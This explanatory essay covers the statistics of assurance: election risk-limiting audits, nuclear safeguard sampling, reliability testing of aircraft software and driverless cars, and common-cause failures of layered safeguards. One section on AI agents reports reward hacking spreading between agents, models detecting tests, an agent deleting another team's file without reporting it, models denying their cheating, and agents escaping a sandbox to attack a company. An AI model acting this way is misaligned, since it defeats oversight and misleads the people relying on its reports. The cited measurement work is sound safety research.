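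[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2 − 2s)]

The denominator is the average amount that one ballot adds to the logarithm of T, and the numerator is the amount that logarithm must rise, plus a small allowance for overshooting. At a 5% risk limit, a 55 to 45 result gives 3.0434 / 0.0050084, or about 608 ballots, and a 51 to 49 result gives 3.0056 / 0.00020001, or about 15,027.

| Reported result | T is multiplied by (A / B) | Average ballots at a 5% risk limit |
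|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 1.2 / 0.8 | 153 |
| 55–45 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 608 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 1.05 / 0.95 | 2,415 |
| 51–49 | 1.02 / 0.98 | 15,027 |

A rougher formula, 2 ln(1/α) divided by the square of the margin, gives 599 ballots for a 10% margin and 14,979 for a 2% margin, so the figures look right. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) also gives about 2,400 for a 5% margin. It warns that these are averages, and that officials who want a 90% chance of finishing with their first sample should draw two to four times as many. For a 51–49 result, that means 30,000 to 60,000 ballots.

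BRAVO can also waste a lot of work when the machines report the right winner but the wrong share. Suppose they report 60–40 and the true result is 52–48. Each vote for B now multiplies T by 0.8, and at a true share of 52% these decreases outweigh the increases from votes for A. T tends to shrink, and the audit will probably end in a full hand count that confirms A won. The full count takes time but doesn't raise the risk of a wrong result. Stark's ALPHA method reduces the waste by estimating the winner's share from the ballots already drawn instead of relying on the machines.

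Real audits also draw ballots in batches, because doing a calculation after every ballot is inconvenient. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which BRAVO would have stopped after 22 ballots. Auditors who checked T only after every 20 ballots would have missed that point and continued to 80. Rules designed for batches need about half as many ballots as BRAVO applied this way, although the proof of their risk limit holds only if auditors fix the batch sizes in advance.

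### Comparing each ballot with the machine's record

Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the machines keep a separate record of how they read each one. Suppose A's reported margin over B is 2% of the ballots. Moving one vote from B to A changes the margin by two votes, so if A didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. Each ballot drawn at random then has at least a 1% chance of not matching its record. The chance that 300 ballots in a row all match is at most 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so 300 matches are enough for a 5% risk limit. BRAVO would need about 15,000 ballots for the same contest.

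Scanners misread a few faint marks, so a practical rule has to allow for some mismatches. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 240 ballots for a 2% margin if they all match the machine's records. The auditors need another 70 if the machine recorded no vote on a ballot that has a vote for B. They need another 350 if it recorded that vote as a vote for A, since a working scanner should almost never do that.

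In either kind of audit, the number of ballots to check depends mainly on what share of them would have to be wrong for the reported result to be wrong, and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. This is why Appel and Stark's figure for California is about 80 ballots out of seven million.

### Colorado and Georgia

Colorado completed the first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2017 (Colorado Department of State, *A new kind of election audit*, 2017). Fifty counties compared ballots with machine records, and six that couldn't do this used ballot polling with a 20% risk limit (McBurnett, *CO Risk-Limiting Audits*, 2018). The other eight either counted by hand or had no election. The audits covered only single-county contests because efficient methods for combining counties did not yet exist (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA)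 Program*, 2018). The state has since added statewide contests and lowered its risk limit for comparison audits from 9% to 3%.

*Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits* (McBurnett, 2023) gives figures for 2022. McBurnett is a software developer who worked on the teams that wrote the state's audit software. Auditors examined 6,454 of about 3.5 million ballot cards (a long ballot may take up several cards) and compared 233,223 votes with the machine records. They found 186 mismatches, or 0.08%. McBurnett tentatively attributes 160 of these to mistakes made during the audit. Staff had fetched the wrong ballot in 116 cases, and the audit board had made a mistake in the other 44.

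Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025), which announced the state's November 2025 audit, states that no audit has ever found a discrepancy caused by a voting system "not working as intended". But six of the mismatches in 2022 came from what the state calls a limitation of the voting system. Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* explains that if a voter crosses out a choice and doesn't make another, the machine may still count the crossed-out one. In that case the machine is working as intended, but the specification is wrong for that voter.

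A successful audit of one contest doesn't limit the risk for others on the same ballot. In 2022 auditors collected data on 981 contests but ran risk-limiting audits for only 68, some of them partial. The 2023 contest for mayor of Arvada, a Denver suburb, had a margin of about 1% and was not chosen for a risk-limiting audit. Auditors happened to draw 46 ballots from that contest in the main county, and all 46 matched. McBurnett puts the measured risk at about 80%, so an audit could easily have looked this clean even if the wrong candidate had won. He would rather see officials audit a close contest at a 50% risk limit than a landslide at 3%.

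Officials can also test the wrong claim. Joe O'Dea won Colorado's 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate, but Ron Hanks led in some counties. The state audited the local margins in 16 counties as if each county had its own winner. Where Hanks led, finding extra votes for O'Dea would have prolonged the audit, even though those votes would have made O'Dea's statewide win more secure.

Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that BRAVO would have needed some 900,000 draws on average at a 5% risk limit. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point. Officials instead counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. The hand count gave Biden a lead of 12,284 votes, compared with 12,670 in the results the state then certified. Through the count, officials also found more than 5,000 votes that four counties had left out of their first totals. Floyd County had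 not scanned about 2,600 ballots, and elsewhere staff had not uploaded the votes from some memory cards.

The 2024 race was less close, and a sample was enough. Counties hand-counted 442 batches of ballots at a 5% risk limit, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). The hand count matched the machine count exactly in 381 batches, and the state considered the differences in the other 61 to be within the expected margin of error.

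### What the risk limit takes for granted

BRAVO's proof applies to the paper in the boxes, so it gives no protection if somebody hacks the machines and then swaps enough stored ballots to match. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check first that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Without convincing evidence of this, they write, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". Officials also need an accurate manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each box. If the manifest omits a box, the audit cannot sample ballots from it, and the stated risk limit may be wrong.

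Critics object most strongly to audits of machine-marked ballots. In Georgia, most people who voted in person in 2020 and 2024 made their choices on a touchscreen, which then printed the ballot. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a full hand count will repeat the error. Stark's *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2020) argues that an audit of such printouts can't limit the risk of a wrong outcome, unless "correct" means whatever the paper shows. On this view, Georgia's 5% described only how well the scanners had read the paper, not the chance of catching a wrong winner.

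In 2008, Rivest classed these machines as software-independent, but only on the assumption that enough voters would check the printout. If they didn't, he wrote, voters might need more education. His assumption looks too optimistic, because only 7% of voters noticed the errors in the misprint experiment that Appel and Stark cite. Hand-marked ballots avoid the problem, although some disabled voters need a machine.

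The draw also has to be fair. If cheats know which ballots the auditors will examine, they can leave those alone and change the rest. Colorado rolls 20 ten-sided dice in a public meeting and uses the digits as a seed, a starting number for a published program that picks the ballots. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can run the program and get the same list. But McBurnett points out that Colorado had stopped publishing its manifests before the roll and had moved the roll to Zoom, where a sceptic could suspect a recording. He also wants the state to publish the machines' record of each ballot before the draw. Otherwise an insider who had falsified records could wait for the list and correct only the records of the ballots on it.

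A losing candidate who wasn't in the room can check all this only if officials publish the evidence in the right order. A fair random draw that nobody can verify still limits the chance of a wrong result, but the loser has little reason to believe the result.

### Inspecting a plutonium store

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar mathematics to check that countries don't secretly turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors face much the same problem as election auditors. The operator of a storage site lists what the containers hold, and the inspectors need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the operator.

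The IAEA must first decide how large a theft it wants to detect. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should be able to detect that this much is missing. The time allowed is shorter for material closer to being usable in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard timeliness goal |
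|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The agency then chooses a detection probability. Its planning levels have been 90% for high, 50% for medium and 20% for low.

Suppose a store has 100 containers, each supposed to hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. To steal 8 kg, the operator could empty ten of them and fill them with something that looks and weighs the same. Inspectors choose 20 containers at random and test the contents. The first falsified container escapes if it is among the 80 they leave closed, which has a probability of 80/100. Given that, the second escapes with a probability of 79/99, and so on. The chance that all ten escape is

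(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Opening 19 containers would give about 89%, so 20 is the smallest sample that meets a 90% target.

For larger numbers, inspectors can use an approximation. If the store has N containers, d of them are false, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every false one, the sample should be about N × (1 − β^(1/d)). In this example, the formula gives 20.6, slightly more than the exact answer.

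This sample has to grow with the size of the store, unlike the sample in an election audit. In an election with a 2% margin, at least 1% of the ballots must be wrong for the outcome to be wrong, however many people voted. But 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb whatever the size of the store. If the store had 1,000 of these containers, the thief would still need only ten, and the inspectors would have to open 205 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it had 100 containers with 4 kg in each, the thief would need only two, and the inspectors would have to open 69 for the same chance of finding at least one.

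The thief can also take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers, which yields the same 8 kg and leaves every container with 90% of its plutonium. A detector that shows only whether plutonium is present would find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many containers with precise measurements on a few. They also use seals and cameras so that nobody can refill a container between visits or move plutonium from one they have already checked.

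A failed check also has different consequences. When an election audit finds too many errors, officials count all the ballots and correct the result, but finding that plutonium is missing doesn't recover it. The IAEA therefore needs timeliness goals as well as detection probabilities. A 90% chance of discovering a theft a year later would help little if the thief could build a weapon in a few weeks.

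### Iraq's undeclared sites

The 90% applies only to the containers on the operator's list. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and checked the reactor fuel that the government had declared. In November 1990 they accounted for all of it. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. It had built a plant at Tarmiya that used magnets to separate the uranium-235, and had done some of the secret research in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

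A larger sample would not have helped, because random sampling requires a complete list to draw from, and a government that hides a plant leaves it off the list. Inspectors who measured every gram of the declared fuel would have been certain to detect a theft from it, but they would still have learned nothing about Tarmiya.

Declared material can occasionally reveal a hidden programme. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, so there was probably more plutonium than it had declared. The analysis could show this because the plutonium carried physical traces of its history and came from the same activity that North Korea was hiding. Iraq's reactor fuel had no such connection with the magnets at Tarmiya.

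In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for wider inspections. Countries that accept it let inspectors visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Inspectors also study satellite images, trade records and tips from other governments. These methods make a secret plant harder to hide, but the agency can't calculate a detection probability for them as it can for 100 containers, because nobody knows how many hidden sites there are or where to draw the sample.

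## What testing and operating records can show

Election auditors draw their sample from ballots that already exist, so every ballot has a known chance of selection. Engineers can't sample next year's flights or car journeys, so they run a machine many times, count the failures and assume that future runs will resemble past ones. Most of the difficulty is in justifying that assumption, since the arithmetic is easy.

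### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails in each trial with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

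p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 trials. If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the trials, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Failures raise the bound to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. For a machine that runs continuously, n can be the number of hours it has run.

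### A billion hours

Aviation regulators want each failure that could destroy an airliner, such as the loss of all flight controls, to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators divided the resulting allowance, one in ten million, among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure.

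By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes about three billion hours without a failure. One computer would need 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could confirm such a rate for software in a practical amount of time. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. One of their calculations starts with an engineer who has no reason to favour any failure rate over another. After t hours without a failure, the engineer's probability that the system will survive another s hours is

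t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of running another 1,000 without failure is only one half, and its chance of running another billion is one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good engineering practice and other evidence could support a stronger claim than testing alone, but they didn't think all of it together could make up for so large a shortfall.

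### Starting with other evidence

Inspectors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and no inspector can justify them all. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, the inspector supplies one or two probabilities and assumes the worst case for the rest.

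Suppose a reactor's shutdown software may fail on at most one in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor needs it. The inspectors are 90% confident that the software has no fault that could ever make it fail, and they are unwilling to say more. The method puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above one in 1,000, because that is the unacceptable rate that tests are least likely to expose. After n tests without a failure, the inspectors' probability that the software is good enough is at least

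0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after 747 tests. With the rule of three, the inspectors would have needed about 3,000.

The same prior helps much less with the aviation target. It cuts the three billion hours to about 750 million, which would still take one computer 85,000 years. Inspectors who started 95% confident would need no testing, so for this target nearly all the assurance has to come from the prior.

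The prior must therefore rest on evidence other than the tests it is combined with, such as a machine-checked proof or the record of similar systems from the same developers. A proof alone doesn't justify certainty, since Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems with proofs. A track record has to be fairly long to justify much confidence. If ten earlier systems built the same way had no faults, the 95% upper bound on the share of such systems with faults is still 26%. Bringing it below 10% takes 29 faultless systems, each examined closely enough to find any fault.

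### The driverless car record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

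Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, has since covered almost that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At its earlier pace of four million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days. But the 275 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The human death rate includes crashes like this one, whoever is to blame, so a fair comparison has to include it. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

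Less severe crashes are more common, so the data on them are much stronger. The table shows how many crashes Waymo had and how many average human drivers would have had over the same miles. Both numbers are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
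| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Three serious crashes are enough data to suggest that Waymo's true rate is well below the human rate. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to cause nine on average, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 2%, and nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

The crash rates for human drivers depend on many choices. Waymo takes them from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that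 people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

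ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Both San Francisco figures may be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but they show how much the result depends on the design of the comparison.

Critics mostly object to extending the result to other kinds of driving. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IIHS findings, notes that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles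 in California carry no passenger. Nobody inside the car can be injured on those miles. According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), an association of insurers wants data on claims and repair costs before it will price these miles differently.

These objections don't account for a 95% reduction in serious crashes. Empty cars have no passengers to injure, but that wouldn't reduce injuries to pedestrians, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure them. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive ones.

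### When the past stops being a guide

A software update can change the failure rate immediately. Suppose a company's cars drive four million miles a week and get new software every two months. Each version covers about 35 million miles. Even if nobody dies, that record alone can show only that the version causes fewer than about 8.6 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly eight times the human rate. Engineers can use the older versions' record as prior evidence, but they need a reason to believe the update didn't introduce a new danger. Waymo judges separately for each software release whether its cars are safe enough, and doesn't treat its crash statistics as proof that they are.

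New surroundings have a similar effect. Waymo's statistics come from cities with almost no snow, so they are a poor guide to how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. For AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, the surroundings include other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with some 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this, and the rule of three doesn't apply to the networks because one agent's failure makes the next more likely.

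An adversary can make a rare failure common. If one input in a billion crashes a program, random tests will almost never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that fixed tests of AI agents create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. In public competitions, people who could change their approach got every agent to break its rules, succeeding in one of every 25 chats on average.

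Some systems also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more passing results. AI models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested, and that some misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition.

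### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 AI models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

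The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be chance, so the test is useful to someone choosing between those two AI models. It is less useful for comparing models whose rates are closer. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even a perfect score would not rule out a substantial rate of cheating. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times, which makes 125 runs for 25 scenarios. If those runs were independent, an agent that never cheated in them could still have a true cheating rate of 2.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, and if each scenario counts as a single trial, the upper bound is about 11%. Both figures assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the agent's future work, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to expose cheating. The true rate in ordinary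 use could be much lower, or higher if users give the agents kinds of work that nobody thought to test.

A recorded rate can also be too low because the testers missed some of the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI model to search its test records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined in July 2026 had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents in its own tests had gamed the grading or obtained the solutions. Unless someone notices, such a run counts as a success. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the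 count reliable for the planted loopholes but not for any others the agent finds.

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for real users. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. With so many sessions, chance alone would move these rates by only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

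Results of tests against attackers have to be read differently, because an attacker can keep trying. In a competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant AI model. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker would probably need fewer.

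None of these tests comes close to measuring the chance of a disaster. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and people will accept one catastrophe in ten years, the acceptable rate is one in 3.65 billion tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take about 11 billion test runs without a catastrophe, and the runs would have to be realistic enough that a catastrophe could happen.

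Researchers therefore measure cheating instead, on the theory that the same tendencies can lead to more harmful behavior. There is some evidence for this. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But to estimate the risk of catastrophe from a cheating rate, researchers would also need to know how often cheating leads to catastrophe, which nobody has measured. With a cheating rate of 0.8% and a million tasks a day, one catastrophe in every 10,000 cheats would mean a catastrophe nearly every day, while one in every ten billion would mean one about every 3,400 years.

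## Layered safeguards and how their failures combine

Testing seldom lasts long enough to show that a disaster is as unlikely as people would like. Using several safeguards can reduce the testing needed if they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the odds for the others. By the rule of three, about 300 tests without a failure support the claim that a safeguard fails at most once in 100 demands. If three such safeguards fail independently, all three fail together at most once in a million demands. Supporting that figure would then take about 900 tests instead of three million. But testing each safeguard separately doesn't show whether they fail independently.

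"Defence in depth" is the engineering term for using several safeguards against the same harm. In a typical nuclear power station, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a thick concrete building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material has to get through all of these to reach the public.

The British psychologist James Reason pictured layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, written for emergency doctors, divides the holes into latent conditions, such as understaffing, and unsafe acts by the people dealing with the patient. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, from a US health agency, uses the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. A hospital may have rules for labelling left and right on scans, require the surgeon to sign the correct site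 when first meeting the patient, and check again in the operating room. But these safeguards can fail together. If somebody labels the scan wrongly and the surgeon relies on it when signing, the last check may only confirm the mistake.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for common-cause failures. Let q be the chance that one safeguard fails on a demand, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures whose cause disables all the other safeguards too. With n similar safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is about

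βq + [(1 − β)q]^n

The first term is the chance of a shared cause, and adding more safeguards of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The second is the chance that every safeguard fails for its own reasons. If each of three safeguards fails once in 100 demands and 5% of failures have a shared cause, the result is

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0095³ = 0.0005 + 0.00000086 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure for independent safeguards.

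| Safeguards | Independent | 5% shared causes | 1% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 5% shared causes, a fourth safeguard achieves almost nothing, whereas cutting the shared causes to 1% makes total failure five times rarer.

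Estimating β is the hard part. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) look for groups of components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, but some connections are easy to overlook. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to search for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor because their cables ran close together. The operators had to keep the fuel under water with pumps meant for other purposes.

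### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Because software has no physical parts to damage, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, promoted N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the versions vote on each answer.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But the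 versions failed on the same inputs so often that the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their figures also show how much the shared failures reduced the benefit of voting. A vote among three programs fails when at least two of them fail. If failures were independent, this would happen on about 3 × 0.0007² of inputs, or 1.5 in a million. In the experiment, it happened on 40 in a million. Voting therefore made failures about 18 times rarer, rather than the nearly 500 times expected under independence.

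Avizienis and his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate, and that a rigorous version of the method would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical mistakes in the code, although different mistakes can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

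The critics had a better point about the voting. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and the computer could have detected the disagreement. This is too strict for a train that can stop when its computers disagree, but not for an aircraft in flight, which can't stop and still needs an answer.

### Hard cases and deliberate diversity

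Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why people who never speak to each other might make programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and every program has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict that two programs fail together on one in a million. But on a hard input, both fail with a probability of 10% × 10%, so they fail together on one input in 10,000. If θ(x) is the chance that a newly written program fails on input x, then

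chance that two programs both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers worked in complete isolation.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different algorithms. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure chances under the two methods, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B replaces the variance. A covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if the hard inputs are easy for the second method and a different 1% are hard for it, the two programs never fail together.

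However, engineers rarely know whether two methods tend to fail on different cases. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show this for life-critical systems, because testing the two methods together would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

AI agents have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents running on 23 AI models and had them write programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. In a million test inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

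Much of the overlap in failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest circle containing the points. Agents made this mistake in all three languages, so changing the language was not enough to make the programs fail differently.

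Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But most of the improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger study, with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems, in which votes among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent.

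### Reactor risk, calculated and observed

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare calculations about layered safeguards with decades of experience. Analysts estimate a reactor's core-damage frequency, which is how often per year of operation its fuel would overheat and suffer serious damage. They list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the safeguards that might stop it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in one of 500 such cases, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. This sequence contributes

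1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

per year. The analysts add up all the sequences they have thought of.

In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Later studies of individual American plants mostly gave figures between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, but people disagree about which accidents to count.

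| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011), each as one accident | 2 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, plus Chernobyl (1986) | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| Every reactor that melted in those three accidents | 5 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | about 1 in 2,500 |

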